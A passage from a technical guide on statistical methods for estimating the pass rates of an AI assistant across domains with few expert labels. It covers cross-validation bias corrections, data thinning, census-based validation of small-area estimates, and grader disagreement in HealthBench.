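A logged outcome is available for every answer without extra labeling, but it is a suitable total only if it measures the same thing as the labels. In PRISM, users rated every response, so the overall mean satisfaction is known exactly. A hospital might log how often clinicians copied an answer into a patient's notes, but clinicians may copy wrong answers and ignore correct ones. Forcing the pass rates to match the copying rate would introduce an error into every domain's estimate. Like the share of flagged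 answers, the copying rate in each domain would work better as a covariate in the regression.

If experts graded everything in an earlier period, the total for that period is exact, but it may not apply to the present if the developer has updated the system or users now ask different questions. If only the mix of questions has changed, the evaluator can reweight the old domain pass rates by the new shares. If the system has changed, the old pass rates are still likely to be good covariates, but the new estimates should no longer have to match the old total.

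## Choosing an estimator without knowing the truth

The hospital can't use a trusted total to decide which figure for rare diseases to publish. The labels alone give 0.50, the corrected estimate is 0.52 and the smoothed estimate is 0.71. The hospital wants the method that comes closest to the true pass rates, but it doesn't know those rates.

Machine learning researchers usually handle this problem with cross-validation. They divide the labels at random into $K$ groups, called folds, and leave out one fold at a time. They compute each candidate method's estimate from the remaining labels and compare it with the average of the labels they left out. With few labels per domain, the results can be very misleading.

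### Why held-out labels overstate the error

Dividing ten rare-disease labels into five folds leaves two in each. Suppose physicians would pass half of the 500 answers. The average of two random labels is 0, 0.5 or 1, and its typical distance from the truth is $\sqrt{0.25/2}$, or 0.35. Even a method that correctly estimated the pass rate as 0.50 would appear to have a typical error of 0.35, more than twice the actual error of the corrected estimate.

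To see where this comes from, take one domain with true mean $\theta$. Write $\bar y^{(k)}$ for the average label in fold $k$, and $\hat\theta^{(-k)}$ for a candidate's estimate without that fold. The naive cross-validation score is

$$C_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^K\left(\hat\theta^{(-k)}-\bar y^{(k)}\right)^2.$$

Subtracting $\theta$ from both terms and multiplying out the square gives its average over repeated draws of the labels:

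$$E[C_{\text{naive}}] = \text{MSE} + \text{Var}(\bar y^{(k)}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(\bar y^{(k)},\hat\theta^{(-k)}).$$

The variance term is the same for every candidate (0.125 in the example). The covariance is close to zero if the evaluator picks answers one by one at random, because the labels in one fold are then almost unrelated to the sampling errors in the others. With almost no covariance, the naive score is too high by about the same amount for every candidate, so on average it still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong even on average if she samples whole conversations and spreads the answers from each one across the folds. The covariance is then positive for candidates that rely on the labels, which makes them look better than they are.

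The bias has two sources. Fold-level bias comes from dividing a given set of labels into folds. Sample-level bias comes from which answers the physicians happened to label in the first place. Let $S$ be the set of labelled answers, $\bar y$ the average of all the domain's labels, $d$ the sampling variance of $\bar y$, and $\bar\theta$ the average of the candidate's $K$ estimates. The bias is then

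$$\underbrace{E\left[\text{Var}(\bar y^{(k)}\mid S)\right]-2E\left[\text{Cov}(\bar y^{(k)},\hat\theta^{(-k)}\mid S)\right]}_{\text{fold-level}}+\underbrace{d-2\,\text{Cov}(\bar y,\bar\theta)}_{\text{sample-level}}.$$

For the method that is exactly right, the fold-level part is 0.100 and the sample-level part is 0.025.

An evaluator can use the differences between folds to measure the fold-level bias, but not the sample-level bias, because all the folds come from the same sample. If the physicians labelled an unusually bad batch of answers, the folds' scores will be too low on average.

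Sample-level bias favours candidates that copy the direct estimate. This bias is $d(1-2\kappa)$, where $\kappa=\text{Cov}(\bar y,\bar\theta)/d$. A prediction that uses none of the domain's labels has $\kappa=0$, so this bias raises its score by $d$. The plain average of the labels has $\kappa=1$, so this bias lowers its score by $d$. When the sample happens to be worse than the domain as a whole, the plain average and the held-out averages are all too low, and their agreement makes the plain average look accurate.

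### The adjusted score

Dong and Li (2026), in *Design-Based Cross-Validation for Comparing Small Area Estimators*, remove the fold-level bias. Their adjusted score is

$$C_{\text{adj}} = C_{\text{naive}}-\hat v+2\hat c,$$

where $\hat v$ is the variance of the fold averages and $\hat c$ is the covariance between the fold averages and the candidate's estimates.

With independent random labels, this correction alone can make the ranking worse. Leaving out good answers lowers the average of the rest, and in the naive score the resulting fold-level bias offsets the advantage of copying the labels. The adjusted score loses that offset. The table shows the square root of each expected score for three candidates, assuming a true pass rate of 0.50, ten labels and five folds. The last column shows the results of a later correction that also removes the sample-level bias.

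| Candidate | True typical error | Naive | Adjusted | Debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prediction of 0.50 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Fixed prediction of 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Average of the labels | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The label average has a true error of 0.18 here because cross-validation fits each candidate to only eight of the ten labels. This average gets a better adjusted score than a prediction that is exactly right.

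Dong and Li recognise that the adjusted score leaves a bias that one sample can't reveal, so they calculate how large it could be. For two candidates with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$, the remaining bias in the difference between their scores is at most about

$$2\sqrt{2d\,(V_1+V_2)}.$$

If the scores differ by less than this threshold, the comparison is inconclusive. For the corrected and smoothed estimates of rare diseases, the threshold is 0.077. The squared error of the corrected estimate is only about 0.023, so the smoothed estimate would have to be off by about 0.3 before the procedure could be expected to reject it. Adding domains doesn't lower the threshold, because the overall threshold is a weighted average of the domains' thresholds. Only more labels per domain lower it.

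The bound works better with large samples. Dong and Li simulated 50 surveys of women's literacy in Zambia, each with 1,500 households per province in ten provinces. They compared a model of individual responses with a version that smoothed far too much, and in all 50 surveys the adjusted score showed conclusively that the oversmoothed version was worse. When they compared the individual-response model with a Fay-Herriot model, which was about equally accurate, the result was inconclusive every time.

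They also tested a popular shortcut that leaves out a whole area, predicts it from the others, and compares the prediction with the area's direct estimate. The excessively smoothed model scored better on this test in all 50 surveys. The shortcut measures how well a model predicts an area with no data, but the task is to improve the estimate for an area that has some. Removing an area's data takes away the main advantage of a model that uses them, but hardly affects a model that barely uses them. An evaluator who tests smoothing methods by leaving out one medical specialty at a time could likewise choose a method that smooths too much.

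### The debiased score

Five months after Dong and Li's paper appeared, Kawano and colleagues replaced the bound with an estimate of the sample-level bias, as part of their work on prediction-powered smoothing. Their debiased score is

$$C_{\text{deb}} = C_{\text{adj}}-d+2\,\text{Cov}(\bar y,\hat\theta),$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the candidate's estimate from all the labels.

The covariance measures how strongly the candidate varies with the direct estimate, and it can be calculated from one sample because the evaluator knows each candidate's formula. For the average of the labels, it is $d$. For a corrected estimate, it depends on how the experts' grades vary with the judge's errors. For a smoothed estimate, it is the covariance of the estimate being smoothed, multiplied by the weight on that estimate. In rare diseases, the covariance is 0.0167 for the corrected estimate and 0.0022 for the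 smoothed one, while $d$ is 0.0278. The adjusted score would therefore be about 0.006 too low for the corrected estimate and 0.023 too high for the smoothed one. These errors are enough to make the corrected estimate look better even if the smoothed one were exactly right.

The debiased score assumes that the candidate's estimates without one fold average out to its estimate from the full sample, apart from a remainder that shrinks in proportion to the total number of labels. This holds exactly for an equally weighted average of labels in folds of equal size. It is less certain for a smoothed estimate with few domains, where the estimated between-domain variance might be zero in some fits and positive in others. The score also measures the error with one fold missing, so it slightly overstates the error of the estimate the evaluator will publish. Using more folds reduces this overstatement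 but leaves fewer labels in each fold.

For a single domain, the debiased score adds less than its formula suggests. If a candidate is a fixed prediction $p$ that uses none of the domain's labels, the folds cancel and the score becomes

$$C_{\text{deb}} = (p-\bar y)^2-d.$$

This score is the squared gap minus the sampling variance, the same kind of calculation that gave unstable and sometimes negative estimates of the design MSE. For a prediction of 0.74 in rare diseases, the score is 0.030, which implies a typical error of 0.17. If the physicians had passed seven of the ten answers instead of five, the score would have been −0.022. *Evaluation of Synthetic Small-area Estimators Using Design-based Methods* (Lahiri and Pramanik, 2019) describes the same weakness in error estimates for single areas. The score becomes useful when averaged over many domains, because much of the noise cancels.

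### Splitting the estimates instead of the labels

Cross-validation needs the individual labels. *On Data Thinning for Model Validation in Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Parker and Li, 2026) studies data thinning, which needs only each domain's direct estimate and its sampling variance, so it would suit an outside evaluator who can't see individual labels.

Data thinning uses random noise to split one estimate into two independent ones. Let $z$ be a direct estimate with variance $d$, and choose a fraction $\epsilon$ of its information for fitting. Draw noise $u$ with mean zero and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d$, and set

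$$z_1=\epsilon z+u,\qquad z_2=(1-\epsilon)z-u.$$

The two parts have a covariance of $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d$ because they share $z$, and the noise adds $-\epsilon(1-\epsilon)d$, which cancels it. If $z$ is normally distributed, the parts are then independent. Dividing them by $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ gives two estimates of the same mean, each noisier than $z$. For example, with $\epsilon=0.6$ and a noise draw of 0.05, the corrected estimate of 0.52 for rare diseases becomes 0.60 for fitting and 0.40 for testing, with typical errors of 0.20 and 0.24.

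The evaluator fits each candidate to the first set of estimates and measures its squared distance from the second set, the test estimates. She then subtracts the test estimates' variance, $d/(1-\epsilon)$, and averages over domains. This gives an unbiased estimate of the candidate's error when fitted with only a fraction $\epsilon$ of the information.

The candidates can rank differently on that error than on their error with all the information. At $\epsilon=0.6$, the squared error of a direct estimate rises by two thirds. If the hospital's model is right, the squared error of its smoothed estimate for rare diseases rises by only about 6 per cent, because that estimate hardly depends on the domain's own labels. Thinning therefore tends to favour simple models and heavy smoothing. A larger $\epsilon$ reduces this tendency but leaves less information for testing, so the score becomes noisier.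 Kawano and colleagues recommend setting $\epsilon$ between 0.5 and 0.7 and averaging over about five random splits.

The test used census-survey records from 281 areas of California and treated them as the full population. Each method chose how many map patterns to include in a model of employment rates. Including more patterns allows finer local differences. The most accurate model had 15 patterns. The table shows how far each method's choice typically was from 15, over 50 samples at each sample size.

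| Method | About 47 people per area | About 78 | About 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data thinning | 9.2 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| DIC | 7.0 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| WAIC | 6.8 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| Empirical simulation | 10.7 | 6.8 | 3.7 |

DIC and WAIC are information criteria, which measure how well a model fits the data used to build it and add a penalty for complexity. They can't evaluate a direct estimate, which involves no such model. Empirical simulation adds noise to the direct estimates, fits the models to the noisy versions, and treats the original estimates as the truth. Data thinning had the lowest error over all three sample sizes combined, but the information criteria did better with the smallest samples, where thinning is hurt most by having to split the information.

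Even the smallest samples in this test were, on average, almost five times as large as the ten-label sample for rare diseases. With ten pass-or-fail grades, a direct estimate isn't close to normally distributed, and its estimated variance can be zero. Thinning would then add no noise, the fitting and testing estimates would be identical, and the corrected estimate would appear to have no error.

### Checks against the direct estimates

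Statistical offices have long compared smoothed estimates with direct ones. Brown, Chambers and colleagues (2001) describe four such checks in *Evaluation of Small Area Estimation Methods* and apply them to unemployment in 406 districts of Great Britain over five years.

The bias check fits a line that predicts the direct estimates from the model's estimates. If the model's estimates are unbiased, the line should have a slope of one and pass through the origin. The fitted slopes for the number of unemployed people ranged from 0.989 to 1.017, all within sampling error of one.

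The goodness-of-fit check divides each squared gap between the two estimates by the sum of their variances and adds the results over all districts. If the model is right, the total should be around 406, one for each district. The totals were between 350 and 378. Brown and colleagues call this fit almost too good and suggest that the model's reported errors may have been too large.

The coverage check adjusts the widths of the two estimates' confidence intervals so that 95 per cent of pairs should overlap, then counts how many do. Between 2.7 and 4.2 per cent of pairs did not overlap, again slightly fewer than the expected 5 per cent.

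The last check adds up the model's estimates over larger groups and compares them with direct estimates for those groups. Only this check found a specific weakness. The model consistently underestimated unemployment among women aged 50 and over by around 2 per cent, because its main predictor, benefit claims, is related to unemployment differently in that group. A similar check could reveal an AI judge that is too strict or too lenient across a whole branch of a taxonomy, even when no single domain has enough labels to show it.

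These checks can detect a bad model, but they don't reliably distinguish between reasonable ones. If an evaluator entered the direct estimates as the model's estimates, they would pass the bias and goodness-of-fit checks perfectly, because they would be compared with themselves. Dong and Li likewise object to any comparison with direct estimates from the same sample, because it favours models that follow the noise. The checks also have little power with few labels. In rare diseases, the goodness-of-fit check gives about 1.4 for the gap between 0.52 and 0.71, where a value of about 1 is typical, so the smoothed estimate would pass even if the true rate were 0.52.

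All four checks assess a set of areas together. According to *Two local diagnostics to evaluate the efficiency of the empirical best predictor*, published by Statistics Canada, the earlier literature had no diagnostic for deciding whether smoothing was worthwhile in a single area, apart from attempts to estimate the design MSE.

### The PRISM study

The strongest evidence for the debiased score comes from the PRISM chatbot ratings, where Kawano and colleagues could compare the score with the actual errors. They treated all 68,371 ratings, given by 1,500 people, as the population. The 63 domains combine 21 chatbot models with three types of conversation and contain between 423 and 1,809 responses each. A random tenth of each domain provided the labels, 6,837 in all or about 108 per domain. (An earlier demonstration on the same data used a deliberately biased draw, but this test did not.)

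One of the seven candidate estimators used the labels alone. The other six were two versions each of the tuned correction, the smoothed estimate, and the smoothed estimate with a taxonomy. The first version used only the AI judge, and the second also used each response's length, whether it answered the opening prompt, and whether the user chose it when continuing the conversation.

The table shows the results for one sample, using five folds and weighting each domain by its number of responses. The last column gives each candidate's actual typical error over 100 samples, which an evaluator would not know.

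| Candidate | Debiased score | Average width of 95% interval | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 2.90 | 10.5 | 2.51 |
| Tuned correction, judge | 2.75 | 10.0 | 2.42 |
| Smoothed, judge | 2.43 | 9.0 | 2.25 |
| Tuned correction, judge and content | 2.39 | 8.9 | 2.15 |
| Smoothed with taxonomy, judge | 2.07 | 8.6 | 1.94 |
| Smoothed with taxonomy, judge and content | 1.72 | 7.6 | 1.72 |
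| Smoothed, judge and content | 1.09 | 5.6 | 1.53 |

The score put all seven candidates in the correct order. It also showed that the taxonomy helped when the model used only the judge but hurt once it included the content. But the best candidate's score of 1.09 was well below the candidate's average error of 1.53, so the score from one sample can still understate the error.

The chosen method made the most difference where labels were scarce. In the quarter of domains with the least precise direct estimates, its intervals averaged 7 points wide, compared with 15 using the labels alone. Users were also least satisfied in those domains, which makes precision there especially useful.

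Kawano and colleagues then repeated the exercise on 100 samples and compared four ways of choosing among the candidates. Two used cross-validation on the whole sample, one with the naive score and one with the debiased score. The other two divided the labelling budget between two independent samples, one for fitting the candidates and one for testing them, and refitted the chosen candidate to all the labels. The rank correlation in the table is 1 when a procedure puts the candidates in the right order.

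| Procedure | Actual error of the chosen candidate | Rank correlation | Reported error divided by actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debiased score | 1.543 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Naive score | 1.528 | 0.88 | 4.00 |
| Half for fitting, half for testing | 1.557 | 0.78 | 2.59 |
| 80% for fitting, 20% for testing | 1.678 | 0.62 | 3.54 |

Selecting with naive cross-validation worked about as well as selecting with the debiased score, and its average result was almost identical to that of always choosing the best candidate. The formula for its bias predicts this when the labels are independent, because the noise in the folds raises every candidate's score by about the same amount. With the adjusted score, every comparison was inconclusive, so it never led to a choice.

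The advantage of the debiased score is therefore that it measures the size of the error more accurately. With the naive score, the evaluator would choose a good method but believe its typical error was about 6 points instead of 1.5. She might then discard usable estimates or pay for labels she didn't need. The debiased score overstated the error by only 7 per cent on average. With twice as many labels, the overstatement was 11 per cent, while the naive score was still 3.67 times the true figure.

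A simple correction could probably have removed much of the naive score's error. Each fold had about 22 labels per domain, so the held-out averages had a typical error of about 6 points, which accounts for nearly all of the overstatement. An evaluator with independent labels can estimate the variance of those averages and subtract it from the score. Dong and Li note that this makes the score unbiased when the fitting and testing samples are independent. The figures of 2.59 and 3.54 describe split samples without this correction, and Kawano and colleagues don't report how the debiased score compares with corrected ones. Even with the correction, splitting the sample would have ranked the candidates less reliably, because subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change their order.

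### With ten labels per domain

The debiased score has been tested against known errors only on PRISM, using an average of at least 108 randomly sampled labels per domain. The candidate estimators were also easy to tell apart, since the worst one's error was more than 60 per cent larger than the best one's. Part of that difference came from knowing which responses users had chosen, because users rated those responses much higher. A hospital may not have an auxiliary variable that informative.

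Nobody has tested the score with ten labels per domain, but its behavior can be roughly calculated. Suppose thirty specialties have ten labels each, with a sampling variance of 0.025, and a regression's predictions are typically off by 0.06. The predictions' average squared error is then 0.0036, but the debiased score would vary around that value with a standard deviation of about 0.007 and would be negative in roughly a third of samples. The score could still be used to show that the regression was better than the labels alone, whose average squared error of 0.025 is several times that standard deviation.

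Choosing between two regressions would be much harder. Suppose one is typically off by 0.06 and the other by 0.08, and their errors are unrelated. Choosing by the score would identify the better one about two-thirds of the time with ten labels per specialty, and about 94 per cent of the time with 108.

Pass-or-fail grades cause another problem when there are so few. If all the labels in a domain agree, the estimated sampling variance is zero, and so is the correction. Kawano and colleagues left such domains out of their results on the Open LLM Leaderboard. With about 27 labels per task type, this removed an average of 0.6 of the 34 domains. With ten labels per specialty, the labels would all agree far more often, especially where pass rates are high. Leaving them out would remove many of the specialties where the assistant does best, and a score based on the rest might favour the wrong method.

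The evaluator also has to decide how much each domain counts. If she weights domains by their number of answers, a method could score best overall while doing badly on rare diseases. Equal weights would give rare diseases more influence but also make the score noisier, because the ten labels there would count as much as the hundred in general medicine. In Dong and Li's analysis of the real Zambian survey, the Fay-Herriot model was conclusively better in the two provinces with the highest literacy, but the overall comparison was inconclusive. They point out that different weights could have changed that result, so an evaluator should fix the weights before she sees the scores.

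## What census comparisons showed about small area estimates

Scores computed from the labels are least reliable when each domain has only about ten labels. Another way to choose an estimator is to test it on a population whose true values are known. Statisticians have done this with censuses, which give near-complete figures for places where a survey interviews few people or none.

### Poor children in US counties

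One of the most detailed tests was of estimates used to distribute US school funding. The federal Title I programme allocates money mainly by the number of poor school-age children in each area. Until the 1997–98 school year, the Department of Education took those numbers from the previous census, which could be a decade old. The Census Bureau then produced newer estimates from a regression. A panel of experts tested them, as described in *Evaluations of County Estimates* (2000), a chapter of the National Research Council's *Small-Area Estimates of School-Age Children in Poverty*, edited by Constance Citro and Graham Kalton.

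The direct estimates came from a national survey of about 50,000 households. Of the 3,141 counties, 1,867 had no household in the survey, so their figures depended on the regression. The regression used tax returns, food stamp records, population figures and the previous census. Where a county had its own survey data, the Bureau combined them with the regression's prediction, much as Fay and Herriot had done. It then adjusted the county figures to agree with its state estimates.

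The panel applied four versions of the regression to 1989 and compared the results with the 1990 census. Two versions predicted the number of poor children and two predicted the poverty rate. In each pair, one used the population under 21 as a predictor and the other used the population under 18. The panel also tried simpler methods, including one that assumed each county's share of the nation's poor children had not changed since the 1980 census.

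| Method | Average error, children per county | Average error, per cent of the county's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Number model, population under 21 | 272 | 15.4 |
| Number model, population under 18 | 268 | 16.4 |
| Rate model, population under 21 | 275 | 17.5 |
| Rate model, population under 18 | 283 | 18.8 |
| Average of the first model and the 1980 census | 286 | 19.0 |
| Shares unchanged since the 1980 census | 570 | 30.1 |

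All four models were off by an average of about 11 per cent of the average county's count of poor school-age children, which was about 2,500. This was half the error of the unchanged shares, which is strong evidence for using a model. But the models' average errors were too similar to help much in choosing between them.

### The college-town error

The panel found larger differences when it grouped the counties by type and added up the signed errors. In the 110 counties where at least a tenth of residents lived in group quarters, such as student dormitories and military barracks, the first model overestimated the number of poor children by 14.2 per cent. In counties with very few such residents, it underestimated the number by 6.7 per cent.

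The cause was a predictor that measured something different in these counties. The model compared the population under 21 with the number of children claimed on local tax returns. A large difference suggested that many families had filed no return, and such families tend to be poor. But parents claim college students on returns filed from the parents' own address, so a college town showed a large difference and appeared to have many poor families.

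The Census Bureau replaced the population under 21 with the population under 18, which leaves out most students and soldiers. Estimates for the 110 counties went from 14.2 per cent too high to 3.2 per cent too low. Yet the average error fell only from 272 children to 268, and the average percentage error rose. Someone comparing the models by average error alone could have missed both the original overestimate and the improvement. The same change made the rate model worse, and the panel could not explain why.

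The panel considered this kind of bias arguably more important than average error, because a model used year after year may cause the same counties to keep receiving too little money. It was willing to accept a somewhat larger average error to get fewer and smaller biases. The Bureau adopted the number model with the population under 18.

That model was still less accurate for counties that had changed unusually. It overestimated the number of poor children by 10.4 per cent where child poverty had fallen most since 1980, and underestimated it by 5.2 per cent where poverty had risen most. Regressions tend to miss extreme cases in this way. The unchanged shares were far less accurate for the same two groups, with an overestimate of 51.6 per cent and an underestimate of 25.2 per cent.

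All four models also overestimated the Pacific states by 6.5 per cent. The Bureau had adjusted all four to the same state estimates, so an error in a state's total affected its county estimates under every model.

Some decisions depend on whether a county is above or below a threshold. Counties with a child poverty rate of at least 15 per cent could qualify for additional grants, and the adopted model put 87.6 per cent of counties on the same side of that line as the census did. It put the rest, about one in eight, on the wrong side. A hospital that sets a minimum pass rate for each specialty should also count how many specialties are put on the wrong side of it.

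### What the survey alone would have suggested

The panel also checked the models against the survey's own estimates, but these checks were sometimes misleading. They suggested that the number models overestimated poverty in metropolitan counties outside the central one, when comparison with the census showed that they underestimated it there by 5 to 7 per cent.

Averaging three years of survey data didn't solve the problem. For rural counties whose economies depend on government, a version of the adopted model gave a 1989 estimate 59 per cent above the survey's, while the adopted model itself was 1 per cent below the census. The survey had few households in those counties, so its sampling error probably explains most of the 59 per cent difference.

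The census was a much better standard, though not a perfect one. According to the National Academies, the census income questions went to a sample of 15 million households, 300 times as many as the survey had, but the results were still variable for some small counties. The census also missed some people and measured poverty slightly differently from the survey. Its national total differed from the survey's by about 6 per cent. The panel rescaled the census figures to remove that difference, so the comparison tests how well the models divided up a total, not whether the total was right. The panel could use only one census because county tax and food stamp data did not exist for 1979.

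### Machine learning against seven censuses

Many poorer countries have no recent census, and their household surveys are too small to produce reliable local figures. Satellite data cover every village, so researchers have trained machine learning models to predict wealth and poverty from these data.

Merfeld, Dang and Newhouse (2025), in *Improving Estimates of Mean Welfare and Uncertainty in Developing Countries*, tested such models on census data from Burkina Faso, Madagascar, Malawi, Mozambique, Sri Lanka, Tanzania and Vietnam. They drew 100 artificial surveys from each census, using the design of a real survey in that country. They then estimated an index of household assets for each area and compared the estimates with the census.

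The standard method was the empirical best predictor, or EBP. It extends the model for Iowa crops, combining a linear regression with an effect for each area, estimated from that area's sample. The other three methods all use decision trees. XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Cubist fits separate linear regressions to different groups of places. Boosted regression forests resemble XGBoost but use one part of the data to build the trees and another to make the predictions. The table gives averages over the seven countries.

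| Result for the asset index | EBP | Cubist | XGBoost | Boosted forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the census | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.894 | 0.838 |
| Mean squared error | 0.165 | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.196 |
| Coverage of 95 per cent intervals | 78% | 85% | 87% | 88% |

XGBoost and Cubist were more accurate than the standard method even though they don't estimate an area effect from local data. Their flexibility evidently mattered more here than the missing area effect, but they had several hundred predictors and many sampled villages to learn from. When the sample includes few villages, a position similar to that of a hospital with 135 labels, Merfeld and colleagues suggest the linear method or a simple version of Cubist.

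The ranking also depended on the country and the measure. In Madagascar, the EBP had the lowest correlation with the census but also the lowest squared error. In Tanzania, its correlation in sampled areas was 0.90, but its intervals contained the true value only 34 per cent of the time. Nearly all the Tanzanian predictions were too low, possibly because some of the satellite data were from 2019, while the census was from 2012.

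Merfeld and colleagues also simulated cash transfers to the areas with the highest estimated poverty in Malawi and Tanzania. Cubist had a clearly lower squared error than the EBP in Tanzania, but choosing areas by the EBP reduced poverty slightly more when the transfers reached a tenth of the population. The poverty results are weaker evidence than the asset results, because the censuses didn't record spending and the researchers had to predict it from assets.

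Errors were often largest in unusual places, which in Madagascar and Mozambique were the richest urban areas. These areas are often sampled because they are populous, but few other areas resemble them. Merfeld and colleagues suggest sampling the richest and poorest areas more heavily. An evaluator could likewise collect extra labels in domains she expects to be unusual.

An earlier version by Merfeld and Newhouse (2023), which covered four countries and used the same simple survey design in each, had reported better results. All three tree methods beat the EBP, and average coverage for assets was between 94 and 97 per cent. The later version added countries, imitated real survey designs and changed some of the methods, so it isn't clear which change lowered the coverage. Still, an evaluator who tests an estimator should draw the trial labels exactly as she will draw the real ones.

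### When the standard of comparison is noisy

Most machine-learning poverty maps have had no census to be tested against. Their developers usually report R², the share of the variation in survey averages that the predictions explain. In the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?*, Paul Corral, Heath Henderson and Sandra Segovia argue that relying on R² can lead to the wrong choice of method.

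Suppose true pass rates differ between specialties with a standard deviation of 0.10, and ten labels in each specialty give a direct estimate with a typical error of 0.15. Exactly correct predictions would explain only about 31 per cent of the variation in the direct estimates, while a method that copied the direct estimates would explain all of it. R² also ignores a constant error in the predictions, as a correlation does.

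As with naive cross-validation, noise unrelated to the predictions does not necessarily change how the methods rank. The ranking becomes unreliable when a method has partly fitted the noise in the averages used to test it, or when two methods were tested against different surveys. A method with a higher R² can also be less accurate if its estimates are consistently biased.

Corral, Henderson and Segovia treated a very large 2015 Mexican survey as a census and drew 500 samples from it. A tree-based method was about as accurate as traditional maps built from individual census records when it had good predictors from the census, but its estimates were not good enough to use when it had only publicly available satellite and map data. In a test with 1,865 municipalities, reported in World Bank (2022) slides, only the direct estimates were noisier than those based on satellite and map data alone.

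### The dispute over Meta's wealth index

The best-known map of this kind is Meta's index of relative wealth, which covers 135 low- and middle-income countries in cells about 2.4 kilometres across. Chi, Fang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Micro-Estimates of Wealth for all Low- and Middle-Income Countries* that it is useful because governments and aid agencies have to decide where help should go, and many existing poverty maps are too old or too coarse to guide them. Even an imperfect current map may be better than a ten-year-old census.

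In *Small Area Estimation in the Era of Machine Learning and Alternative Data*, Tzavidis objects that the index treats the average wealth of surveyed households in a village as the village's true wealth. That average has sampling error, which the Fay-Herriot model was designed to handle. Random error in the training averages does not necessarily bias the predictions, but it makes their accuracy harder to measure, because the difference between a prediction and a village average includes the errors of both.

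Tzavidis also finds it unclear what the index's published error estimates measure, and nobody has compared them with standard ones. The surveys behind the index cover only 56 countries, so many of its predictions are for places with no survey data. He expects the errors at such a fine scale to be too large for practical use. A census comparison could settle much of this dispute where a recent census exists.

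### The evidence on satellite data in 2026

Newer work supports using satellite data, but mainly together with other sources. Newhouse, Merfeld and colleagues found in *Small Area Estimation of Monetary Poverty in Mexico Using Satellite Imagery* that adding imagery to a household survey made poverty estimates for Mexican municipalities more accurate. This is compatible with the poor results Corral and his colleagues got from satellite and map data alone, because a source can improve on a small survey and still be much worse than a census.

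Tzavidis, Perfetti Villa and Chasiotis reviewed the evidence in *On the use of geospatial data in small area estimation* (July 2026). They point out that satellite data describe a household's surroundings, not the household itself, and that predictors which work in one country may fail in another. *A Map of the Poor or a Poor Map?* reports that models of household welfare using only area-level information had lower mean squared errors than direct estimates, but considerable bias in a direction nobody could predict.

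The main advantage of satellite data is that they are current. In Mozambique, Tzavidis and colleagues replaced the 2017 census with the 2007 census, as if the later one had never taken place. The model's estimates then agreed less well with the survey. They underestimated consumption in some areas, especially cities, and so overestimated poverty there.

Acero, Molina and Marín (2026), in *Small area estimation of general indicators in off-census years*, work out the size of this error for a linear model. Let $b_i$ be the old census averages of the predictors in area $i$ minus their current averages, and let $\beta$ be the regression coefficients. The old census then shifts the estimate by $b_i^\top\beta$, so that

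$$\text{MSE}_{\text{old census}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{current census}} + (b_i^\top\beta)^2.$$

The usual error estimate leaves out the last term, so the result looks more accurate than it is. Interviewing more people in the area does not remove the shift. The corrected estimate for an AI system has the same weakness. If the judge's average came from last quarter's answers and was 0.10 higher than it would be on this month's, the estimate would be 0.10 too high no matter how many new labels physicians supplied.

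### A fully labelled trial population

An evaluator can make her own small census. Suppose the hospital picks 60 answers at random from each of thirty specialties and physicians grade them all. At five minutes an answer, the 1,800 labels would take 150 hours. If the physicians' grades are right, each specialty's pass rate on its 60 answers is then known exactly, so the trial doesn't rely on a noisy standard.

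She then hides most of the labels. In each round, she draws ten labelled answers per specialty and runs the whole method on them, including the judge's correction, the choice of predictors, the smoothing and the intervals. Skipping a step would hide the errors that step adds. Ten labels out of 60 are a much larger share than ten out of 500, so drawing them without replacement would make the estimates look too precise. Drawing with replacement, so that the same answer can appear twice, corrects for this.

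Repeating the draw takes almost no extra effort because the physicians have already done their work. The measured coverage of a 95 per cent interval in one specialty has a standard error of about two percentage points with 100 rounds and about one with 500. Kawano and colleagues used the same approach with the Open LLM Leaderboard and PRISM, where complete results already existed.

For each specialty, the evaluator records the average signed error, the mean squared error and how often the interval contained the true rate. She also includes a simple method for comparison, such as last quarter's pass rates or the judge's uncorrected averages, because an elaborate method is only worth using if it does better.

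Next, she groups the specialties by characteristics that might change how a predictor relates to the pass rate, as the panel did with counties. Suppose ten specialties serve mostly doctors, who flag subtle errors that patients miss. A model that uses the share of flagged answers might estimate pass rates 0.06 too low on average for those ten specialties and 0.03 too high for the other twenty. The signed errors would average zero over all thirty, so she would see the problem only by grouping them. She should choose the groups before seeing the results, because if she tries enough groupings, some will show a pattern by chance.

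Running more rounds cannot make up for having few specialties. If only two of the thirty specialties deal with rare conditions, the trial shows how the method performs on those two but provides little evidence about rare conditions in general.

### Why an AI trial goes out of date

A model tested against one census stays useful for some time, because each census covers the same counties with similar questions and the counties change slowly. Even so, shares from the 1980 census were badly wrong by 1989. AI evaluators lack this advantage because an AI system can change that much in a few months, when its developer replaces the underlying model or different people begin to use it.

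Some results of a trial should be more likely than others to hold for the next system. If intervals based on ten pass-or-fail labels are too narrow for one system, they will probably be too narrow for the next, because the main cause is the small number of labels. But the new system may fail in different specialties, the between-domain variance may change, and a predictor that worked well for the old system may become useless.

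If only the judge changes, the new judge can grade the same 1,800 answers, and the evaluator can repeat every round without new labels. If the assistant changes, physicians have to grade its new answers. Even a small random sample of these can show whether the old method's estimates are now too high or too low on average, but finding an error confined to one type of specialty would require many more labels.

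## When graders disagree or a domain has no labels

Physicians often disagree about how to grade an answer, so even a trial on fully labelled answers doesn't give exact pass rates. Some domains have no labels at all.

### How often physicians disagree

HealthBench, a test of medical AI systems in which physicians judged whether responses met written criteria, is one of the largest sources of evidence on grader disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these pass-or-fail grades from 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the graders disagreed on 22.5 per cent of cases. Differences in physicians' strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variance in grades, and differences between criteria accounted for 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent depended on the individual case.

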